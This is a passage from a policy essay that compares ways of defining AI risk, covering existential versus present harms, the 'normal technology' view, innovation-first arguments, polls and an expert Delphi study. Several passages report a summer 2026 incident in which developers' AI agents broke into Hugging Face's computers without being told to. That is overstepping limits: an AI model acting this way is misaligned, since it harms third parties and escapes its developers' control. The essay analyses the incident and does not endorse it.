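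On 1 November, the first day of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris accepted in a speech at the American embassy in London that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She then described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" She asked much the same about an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and about a father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

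Her deepfake example shows a kind of harm that the choice of scope could leave out. Allen & Overy's *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* notes that a government report for the summit excluded the image generator DALL·E 3 as too narrow a system. Software that could only make fake pictures would therefore have been outside the agenda, regardless of the harm it did to the woman in the speech.

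Harris used "existential" to mean the ruin of one life rather than the end of humanity, which avoids the argument from irreversibility. But her proposal didn't depend on this redefinition. She wanted AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, which includes present harms but doesn't put them first. In the same speech, she announced a US institute to test the safety of AI models. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) interprets her as asking "safety for whom?"

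The summit's focus shifted only slightly toward her position. In the chair's statement, the UK government reported substantial discussion of AI's wider effects on society, but the harms it called "particularly pressing" were misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability.

The dispute has continued in American politics. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, Ocasio-Cortez cites surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, and then calls AI's harm to society "existential", much as Harris had. Sanders also hosted a panel on the threat to human survival. Bender and Hanna (2026) treat the panel as a descent into "doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast.

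### Rules by use

A law that puts present harms first defines risk by what a system is used for, which rights it may violate and which groups it affects. It covers uses such as hiring, lending and policing, whatever the size of the model, and sets no minimum number of victims. Many of its duties fall on deployers, the organisations that use the system. The EU's list of high-risk uses and Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination take this approach.

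Deployers have to assess how a system could affect people's rights before they rely on it, which moves part of the burden of proof away from the victim. AlgorithmWatch is developing tools for these assessments that include different groups' views and state the method's limits. Some uses may be so harmful that the law should ban them outright.

Wang shows how much this definition differs from one based on catastrophe by comparing the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers harms such as discrimination, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on mass casualties and major financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and still contribute to the harms the other addresses.

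Placing duties on deployers makes sense because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another, and the deployer knows which job it has. But the deployer can't always correct the model's faults. *Frugal AI* (Gebru, 2026) describes doctors who used OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper to transcribe notes about patients. Whisper sometimes invented text, and in one example it turned a remark about a necklace into a story about a man killing people with a "terror knife". Nobody can check a transcript for such errors unless the recording has been kept.

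A law could require a hospital to keep recordings, but the hospital can't retrain Whisper. Gebru blames the model's design. Older speech recognition systems made mistakes, but they had a defined task and didn't invent whole passages. In her view, a model that accepts any input and may produce any output can never be safe, so she favors specific tools for specific contexts. That fits well with regulating AI by use, but it also implies duties for the developers of general-purpose models, which a law covering only deployers would not impose.

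### Injuries that are not on the list

A list of harms based on past injuries will miss harms that nobody has suffered yet. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) therefore argues that law should address AI as a technology as well as its particular applications. Kolt (2024) adds that leading laboratories are under pressure to outpace one another and so have little reason to look for new dangers themselves.

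The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows the problem in the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, an incident is "serious" if it leads to death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, only the last of these could plausibly apply to the attack. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems in use and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. An incident in which models break into another company's computers could therefore fail to count as serious, though it may be an important warning.

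Lists can miss harms to individuals too. A study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, a companion chatbot, found harassment, verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm, according to Stanford HAI. Most AI safety frameworks don't cover harm that develops through a relationship with a chatbot.

One reply is to list the interests the law protects instead of the ways AI has injured them. Laws against discrimination apply to hiring software that their drafters never imagined, and deepfakes are a new means of harassment, a harm that long predates them. This approach works well when a new technology hurts people in familiar ways, but less well for the Hugging Face attack. Hacking is already a crime, but criminal liability usually requires a person who intended it, and in this case the agents acted without being asked.

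People who put present harms first also argue that dealing with them builds the capacity to deal with later ones. The open letter to Sunak said that success would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and Loi and his co-authors want today's decisions to produce institutions that can handle whatever comes. Some of that capacity would clearly carry over. A regulator that can inspect company records, collect incident reports and withdraw a product could use the same powers against a model that helps to make weapons. Its technical skills would not carry over as well, because auditing a bank's lending decisions does not teach anyone to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology. And if Bengio is right that some disasters leave no second chance, an institution that learns only from injuries would learn too late to prevent them.

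Courts could also respond to near misses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe too large to insure. Suppose a system does $1 million of damage in an incident that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing $100 billion. The company would pay $1 million for the harm and $100 million for the risk. The case would begin with a known injury, but nearly all of the award would depend on the one-in-a-thousand estimate, which is as hard to establish as any other probability of an AI catastrophe.

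## Two views that reject both framings: ordinary technology and faster innovation

Some people would start with neither catastrophe nor present harms. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary regulators and better defences to cope with most of its dangers. Many technology investors and some US officials worry more about what people lose if AI comes late, or if China gets ahead. Both groups distrust controls on powerful models, but they want very different things from government.

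### Harm at the speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. The word doesn't mean minor, since they put electricity and the internet in the same class.

They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and the adoption of those products. Economies change through adoption, which is slow. Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their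 mistakes happen on real roads.

If AI affects people mainly through its use, most of its risk comes from its use too. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee with a personalised email. A model that writes the email cannot distinguish a marketing campaign from a fraud, so a model strict enough to refuse criminals would also refuse marketers. Email filters and browser warnings, by contrast, work regardless of who wrote the message.

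The argument that adoption is slow is more convincing for jobs than for attacks. Suppose researchers need two years to develop a capability and hospitals need another ten to reorganise around it. Doubling the speed of research brings the benefit after 11 years instead of 12. A criminal who has nothing to reorganise gets the capability after one year instead of two, so defenders lose half their time to prepare.

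In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson pressed Narayanan and Kapoor on the dangers of misuse. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they concede that slow adoption of AI doesn't hold back an attacker. They argue that the risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society prepares.

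### Deciding without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the method of multiplying a catastrophe's probability by its cost. Forecasters have neither past cases nor a precise model like the one for poker, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Differences that large can determine whether the safety regime in the earlier example, which guards against a $240 billion disaster, pays for itself. An official could therefore cite a respectable forecaster to justify either decision.

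The effects of a policy are just as uncertain. Limiting who can build powerful models might keep them from terrorists, but it would also make more of the economy depend on a few models. One flaw could then expose everybody who used them.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does great harm by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurement resolved the question. The comparison supports more measurement, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research on risks and collect evidence about how people use AI. It gives less support to delaying precautions until the risk is known, because nobody knows whether research on AI will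 settle the question in time.

They also make a political argument that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, it should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. But people exposed to danger from somebody else's model can also reasonably reject that danger.

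Part of their own programme fails the second test. They favour competition and open model releases, while admitting that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and change course if necessary. This approach is defensible, but it depends on thinking superintelligence unlikely, which is a probability judgment even without a stated number.

### Resilience and sector regulators

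They most want resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed repairs faster, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Governments could defend against biological attacks by requiring better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI.

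Narayanan and Kapoor think controls on who can have powerful models are more brittle. The techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders a few months, which can still help a hospital repairing its software.

They call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it has of these three features: it acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The testing law that Amodei proposed in June 2026 has the first feature but not the third, since Congress would have to pass it. Whether it has the second depends on the danger. A developer isn't directly responsible when a terrorist misuses its model, but it's hard to name anyone else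 who is responsible when the developer's own agents attack another company without being told to.

For most risks, they would rely on each sector's regulators. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader while Cruise lost its licence and then closed. They also discuss Tesla and Uber, but four companies are too few to show that safety rules caused this outcome, though the licence clearly mattered. They give social media as a counterexample, since harms there are hard to trace to a recommendation algorithm and regulators acted slowly. Harm from hiring software can be just as hard to trace, so sector regulators may do worst with some of the harms people already suffer.

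Narayanan and Kapoor are also wary of lists of high-risk uses. Hiring and insurance involve consequential decisions but also routine tasks such as reading scanned forms, and labeling the whole field high-risk could burden both equally. They are still closer to the present-harms camp than to Bengio or Amodei. If AI is a normal technology, they write, discrimination, job losses, surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than the catastrophic risks. Unlike many in that camp, they want governments to promote adoption as well as regulate it.

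They acknowledge that resilience is hard to put into practice, because it needs many agencies, hospitals and utilities to act and the US government is bad at coordinating them. By contrast, a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) argues that people find destructive uses of a technology before constructive ones, and that society has lost its ability to consistently absorb such shocks. If so, resilience is more necessary but harder to achieve.

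### The revision of November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position with Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher. By his own account, Bommasani was the lead author of the California report that led to the first US laws on frontier AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed.

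Calling AI "transformative" is a smaller concession than it seems, because the 2025 essay used the same word for electricity. Their view has changed more on AI that does AI research. In 2025 they thought the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects. Now the first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers, where AI is advancing rapidly, and open-ended tasks.

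Evidence for that gap comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, six days, $3,000 in model credits and further credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. Both runs ended with over half of the model credits unspent.

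The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one question, with a different model and software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Newer models have since surpassed both models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a similar limit when they asked models to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers. Results inside the companies look more impressive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of research tasks lasting two to four hours. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, and Lorica (2026) summarises its findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

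| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Udinmwen | Checking training runs at OpenAI | 79% success |
| Udinmwen | Research tasks of two to four hours at OpenAI | 46% success without human help |
| Udinmwen | Complex coding for the systems that run models | 25% success |
| Lorica | Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks | About twice the earlier pace (range 1.1 to 2.9) |
| Owen and Bye | Discovering a new training technique | At most 15% of the human paper's gain |
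| Kirgis and colleagues | Two open-ended research papers | Both rejected, with 2/6 and 1/6 |

The results fit the idea of a chasm, but they don't show that it will keep growing. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimate of the acceleration falls from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, agents may already be speeding up researchers' work, even though they can't write a good paper themselves. That weakens any forecast of slow technical progress but leaves the argument about slow adoption mostly intact.

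The attacks of summer 2026 are a harder test of this view. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system which took its instructions too literally, or ignored the law to finish a task, would fail in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. But the models that broke into Hugging Face could do so without being adopted by any customer. The damage was small and the developers could respond, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn. However, the harm came from development, and a regulator responsible only for hospitals or banks would have had no authority over it.

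Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, treats these predictions as already false or soon to be false, but grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. Being wrong about persuasion would weaken their argument more than being wrong about forecasting, because people may struggle to control a system that can talk them into acting against their own interests.

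### Delay as the danger

People who put innovation first start with the benefits lost by waiting. Andreessen's manifesto counts deaths that AI could have prevented among the harms of slowing it down. If a rule delays a good diagnostic tool for a year, some patients die who would otherwise have lived, but databases of AI incidents don't include them because nobody can identify them. A broad definition of risk can therefore cause harm even if every company follows the resulting rules and no product hurts anyone.

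The cost may also fall unevenly. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, call bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups, which their firm invests in. A law that cost each developer $2 million a year would take a fifth of the budget of a start-up spending $10 million, but only one fifty-thousandth of a budget of $100 billion, so it could protect the largest developers from competition. A threshold that exempts small developers answers much of this objection, but not all of it, because many start-ups build on other companies' models and would suffer if a law kept those models off the market.

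Andreessen and Horowitz also consider American technological supremacy as important as any other political issue. David Sacks, an investor President Trump chose to advise him on AI, said in June 2026 that the United States could lose a narrow lead over China by regulating too heavily, according to BanklessTimes' *David Sacks* (2026).

How much a rule would shrink the American lead over China depends on whether it delays releases or slows progress itself. If the United States were six months ahead and China moved at the same speed, a two-month review before each release would cut the lead in released models to four months and leave it there. The lead in research need not shrink if developers kept working during the review. A rule that slowed American progress by a fifth would erase the six-month lead in two and a half years. The security argument is therefore much stronger against Amodei's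 speed limit than against his tests.

The gains of 2026 make a lead in the race matter more. If progress has doubled in speed, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a one-year lead did before. But a lead doesn't protect a country from its own models, and the agents that attacked outsiders that summer belonged to American companies. Narayanan and Kapoor add that national power depends heavily on how well a country spreads a technology through its economy, which a race to build the best model leaves out.

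There is also little sign that existing rules have stalled the leading companies. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. That finding does not cover start-ups, and existing rules are light compared with a power to block releases. Rules can even speed adoption. After US aviation regulators set clear requirements for small drones in 2016, registrations and commercial uses rose quickly.

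### Narrow definitions and one national rule

The innovation-first view implies that the law should define AI risk narrowly, ideally as conduct that is already illegal. In September 2026 Trump promised not to stifle the industry and said that the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with bad uses. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) supports relying mainly on existing laws, with modifications, because AI is a tool with different uses in different sectors. Lind cites Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, in support. But the post by Khan that Lind quotes calls for new efforts alongside the enforcement of old laws, which is a much weaker claim than saying old laws are enough.

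A narrow federal definition of AI risk does little for a company if California or New York can adopt a broader one, because building one product that satisfies the strictest state will often be simplest. Supporters of this view therefore want a single national rule that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategist called the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", while the company's president helped fund a political committee seeking to override the states. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, says the investment firm helped launch a $100 million committee and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but 50 conflicting definitions would be expensive even for a company that does no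 lobbying.

By June 2026 Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt was mocking the investors for backing a president who had begun to restrict AI. In the R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* (2026), Adam Thierer, who generally favours light regulation, complained of "the worst of all worlds", with arbitrary decisions by officials and a paralysed Congress.

A national rule can be a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which lets them add protections. With Democrats due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the discussion to shift to a floor. A floor would give companies a common minimum but leave California free to define risk more broadly, so it would not remove the expense that led them to ask for a national rule.

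## The case for letting the public decide

Whether Congress or California defines AI risk, officials will write the definition, with companies and researchers advising them. Some risk scholars object to that arrangement more than to any particular definition. They argue that choosing which harms count is a value judgment, on which a computer scientist has no more authority than a bus driver, so the people exposed to a danger should help choose.

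### Risk as a game with negotiable rules

Slovic compares risk to a game. Games can have opponents or time limits, but no feature appears in all of them, and players have to agree on the rules before anyone can win. He thinks risk has no fixed set of features either. Probability and deaths usually matter, but it can also matter whether people chose the exposure and whether they benefit from it. He asks whether 50 deaths in separate car accidents are equivalent to 50 in one plane crash. People can't answer that from statistics on how often each happens.

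Slovic's remedy was to involve affected people in assessing the risk as well as in making the final decision, through negotiation, mediation and oversight committees. He expected this to make the analysis more relevant and the result easier to accept, but he warned that it would not work quickly.

*Understanding Risk*, the 1996 report by the US National Research Council, recommends much the same. Scientists still do the analysis, but officials and affected people discuss from the start what to analyse and which options to compare. The National Academies give examples of what goes wrong otherwise. In the 1970s, analysts compared coal with nuclear power without considering slower growth in electricity demand. Later, the government spent billions of dollars assessing permanent burial of nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, when many people would have preferred a study of temporary storage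 and a fuller debate about whether to bury the waste. In both cases, outsiders could have improved the analysis by adding an option, even if they knew less physics than the analysts.

Better analysis can't settle every objection. Advocates of adding fluoride to drinking water say it is safe and good for teeth. Some opponents dispute the science, but others object that treating the public supply leaves people no choice. A more precise estimate of fluoride's danger to bones wouldn't resolve that second objection, just as a more accurate hiring tool wouldn't satisfy an applicant who doesn't want software to judge her at all.

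### What lay fears can cost

The main argument for leaving risk to experts is that public fear can misdirect spending. Slovic reports that in the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency spent most of its budget on hazardous waste, mainly because the public thought old waste sites were the worst environmental threat. Experts considered indoor air pollution more serious. Society also spent large sums to prevent one expected death from radiation or toxic chemicals, and little to prevent one on the roads.

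Suppose an agency has $100 million. Cleaning up waste saves one life per $50 million, and rebuilding dangerous road junctions saves one per $1 million. The agency can save two people or 100. Voters could reasonably give extra weight to deaths from waste, since the victims never agreed to the exposure. But the clean-up is the better choice only if one death from waste matters as much as 50 on the road, and few voters seem likely to defend that ratio once they see it.

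Costs like these led Stephen Breyer to propose a group of civil servants with experience in Congress, the White House budget office, and health and environmental agencies. He compared the group to France's prestigious Conseil d'État. Slovic replies that more science is likely to make a conflict worse when people distrust the officials who present it. That may be true, but it concerns whether people will accept a decision and doesn't address the 98 deaths that result from spending the money on waste sites.

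The agency should show voters the figures and then ask for their views. Experts have the stronger claim to decide when people are mistaken about how many lives a measure would save, but the public does when people know the number and also care about something else.

Experts can also be inconsistent. Slovic describes an experiment in which people imagined they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. When the researchers gave the odds as chances of surviving, 18 per cent chose radiation. When they gave the same odds as chances of dying, 44 per cent did. The effect was just as strong among physicians. The result is also a problem for supporters of public decisions, because whoever writes the question can influence the answer.

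### What Americans tell pollsters

Because wording matters so much, Roser (2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*) compared five random-sample American surveys that asked about AI in different ways. The table gives results from two of the pollsters, Pew and Quinnipiac. It also includes a later Quinnipiac question and one from a September AP-NORC poll, reported by Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

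| Poll (2026) | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, 37% in the middle |
| Quinnipiac, March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
| Quinnipiac, September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
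| AP-NORC, September | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

Across the five surveys that Roser compared, the share of people with a favourable view of AI ranged from 9 to 34 per cent, so wording clearly affects the result. But negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. Opinion has also become more negative since 2021, when Pew found about two concerned people for every excited one. The ratio is now more than five to one, although the earlier question used slightly different words.

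Roser takes the answers about human survival to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten it. That seems right, but the answers don't show that 73 per cent of Americans would put extinction ahead of fraud or unemployment. The question names a terrible danger and asks only how concerned people are, so someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 per cent could sincerely answer "very".

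The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults comes closer to measuring priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting American workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. The public therefore gives higher priority to human control, one of Bengio's main concerns, and to the ordinary economic concern of protecting workers than to the race with China that David Sacks cites as a reason for light regulation. However, people rated each aim separately and could call all of them important, while a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose among them.

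Seventy-six per cent of Democrats said that AI is moving too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in the 1980s that people's fears of technology reflect the kind of society they want, and that egalitarians are more likely to see danger in what big companies do. The 22-point gap fits that theory, but most Republicans also said that AI is moving too fast, and the parties hardly differed over human control. Labow also reports that 39 per cent of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. That is a reason to look beyond politicians for a definition of risk, though people who distrust politicians may not want to define it themselves.

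### What 272 experts expect

Experts disagree about AI risk, so the public has no single expert view to accept or reject. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

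The experts estimated the harm that each risk within their expertise would cause by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

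The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, in order of their chance of catastrophe. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Mean severity without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 3.08 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 3.09 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 3.13 |
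| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 3.19 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 3.21 |

"AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers models with abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misaligned AI or an accident. The experts rate its mean severity almost the same as that of false information, but its chance of catastrophe 1.7 times as high. They must therefore expect false information to do more harm when the outcome is not catastrophic. For dangerous capabilities, catastrophic cases contribute 5 × 0.215, or 1.075, to the mean of 3.49. The other 78.5 per cent of cases contribute the remaining 2.415, so their average severity is 3.08, compared with 3.21 for false information.

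Leaving out catastrophes thus reverses the order of all five risks. A reversal is almost inevitable when the means are this close, and most of the gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95 per cent intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap even for the top and bottom risks (16.9 to 26.4 per cent and 8.9 to 18.1 per cent). Still, based on the same experts' answers, a legislator who wants to prevent catastrophe would start with dangerous capabilities, while one who wants to reduce more limited harm would start with false information.

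Even mean severity depends on a value judgment. On the physical-harm scale, level 3 covers 1 to 99 casualties and level 5 begins above a million deaths, but in the average, level 5 counts as less than twice as bad as level 3. Counting expected deaths instead would probably put dangerous capabilities much further ahead.

The order changed again when each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation and large-scale disinformation. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or care about things that the severity scale misses. If the second explanation is right, the experts were like Slovic's laypeople, who judged "risk" by more than annual deaths.

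The percentages call for caution. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but those are for a much larger catastrophe, one that causes 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The percentages for the 18 risks also can't be added together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one disaster could involve several of the risks.

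The experts also rated AI users and other members of the public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. This supports the argument for public involvement, since the people most exposed have little control over the danger. But Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicine have the same division. Passengers can still have a view on how safe flying should be, even though they don't inspect the engines.

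Saeri and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of disagreement among the experts. Better evidence could reduce disagreement about who is vulnerable, because that question is largely factual. Who should be responsible depends largely on values, such as how much blame to assign to a distant cause. The case for involving the public is stronger for responsibility than for vulnerability, although people in Chester, Pennsylvania, knew things about their own exposure that the state had left out.

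### Whose public?

Of the experts who gave a region, 79 per cent were from North America or Europe. Seventeen people were from Asia, where more than half of humanity lives, and two were from Africa.

Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that defining AI risk has become "a new arena for international competition". Tsinghua University in Beijing published the essay, which first appeared in the state-run newspaper China Daily. In Dong's account, the United States emphasises existential risk from frontier models, which makes American companies both the source of danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits its experience in regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good that a few nations shouldn't monopolise. Dong describes this position as a narrative too, one that challenges Western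 dominance.

The description of the United States fits Anthropic better than the Trump administration, which has worried more about falling behind China. Dong also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose dangers are "stark" and objective. But experts and laypeople ranked the risk of nuclear power very differently even though the physics was well understood, which weakens the contrast. A country's interest in a definition also doesn't make the definition wrong. American companies may benefit from talk of powerful models, and the models may still be dangerous.

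The complaint about representation is harder to dismiss, because attitudes to AI differ greatly between regions. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and finds people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In the survey, AI products excite 64 per cent of people in Asia-Pacific and make 52 per cent nervous, compared with 29 and 65 per cent in North America. The Asia-Pacific figures add up to 116 per cent, so at least 16 per cent of people there must feel both excited and nervous.

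Two surveys of 37 countries show that optimism about AI in general can coexist with specific fears. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern overall. Pew's survey found pessimism about jobs and inequality (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). In several countries, including Pakistan and Malaysia, people trusted China more than its Western rivals to regulate AI, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

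A definition based on American opinion would therefore not represent everyone who uses American models. But greater optimism in Asia doesn't make a model safer there. Dong would let countries try different approaches and learn from one another. That seems sensible for hiring software or medical devices, where most of the harm stays in the country that chose the rule. It works much less well for a model that attacks computers abroad, because the victims may live under a stricter definition than the developer.

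### Asking the public to write rules

Polls record what people think before they have discussed a subject, whereas the National Research Council wanted discussion to shape the analysis. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a method between the two. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants couldn't reply to each other, so they deliberated less than a jury does.

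About half of the ideas in the resulting list matched rules Anthropic already used, but the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's list. In 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial model Claude 3.

The advice had some effect, but Anthropic chose the question and decided which answers to adopt. The participants had no public authority, unlike the citizens' board that reviewed gene splicing for the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the 1970s. They were also considering how a chatbot should behave, a much narrower matter than which harms the law should cover or when a government may keep a model off the market.

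## Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many people who want AI rules to start with present harms also object to warnings about extinction, because they think the warnings draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found this complaint often in the popular media but saw little scholarly work that examined it closely. It combines three claims:

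- **The public:** people who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination, fraud or job losses than they otherwise would.
- **Lawmakers:** legislatures pass fewer or weaker rules against present harms than they otherwise would.
- **Money:** foundations, governments and companies spend less on reducing present harms than they otherwise would.

Researchers have directly tested only the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts the public, and they found little support for it. The evidence on lawmakers consists of examples and of counts of what newspapers and politicians discuss, and there is even less evidence on funding. These claims are hard to test mainly because we would need to know what would have happened without the talk of catastrophe. If grants for work on discrimination grew by 10 per cent but would have grown by 30 per cent without the talk of extinction, the talk cost that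 work money even though its budget rose.

### Attention as a scarce resource

The theory behind the complaint is older than the dispute over AI. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, treats public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete. They compete in "arenas" such as newspapers, courts and legislatures. Each arena has a "carrying capacity", the number of problems it can deal with at one time. The limits include a newspaper's pages, a legislature's time and readers' compassion.

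Dramatic and novel problems do better in this competition, though people can also tire of a problem they hear about too often. The amount of harm matters much less than one might expect. *The rise and fall of global health issues* (Smith, Shiffman and colleagues, 2021) reports that HIV/AIDS received nearly a quarter of the $41 billion in international health aid in 2019. It killed about 950,000 people a year, compared with 1.4 million for diabetes and 2.5 million for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. Part of the difference in funding is reasonable, since treating one HIV patient also protects others from infection.

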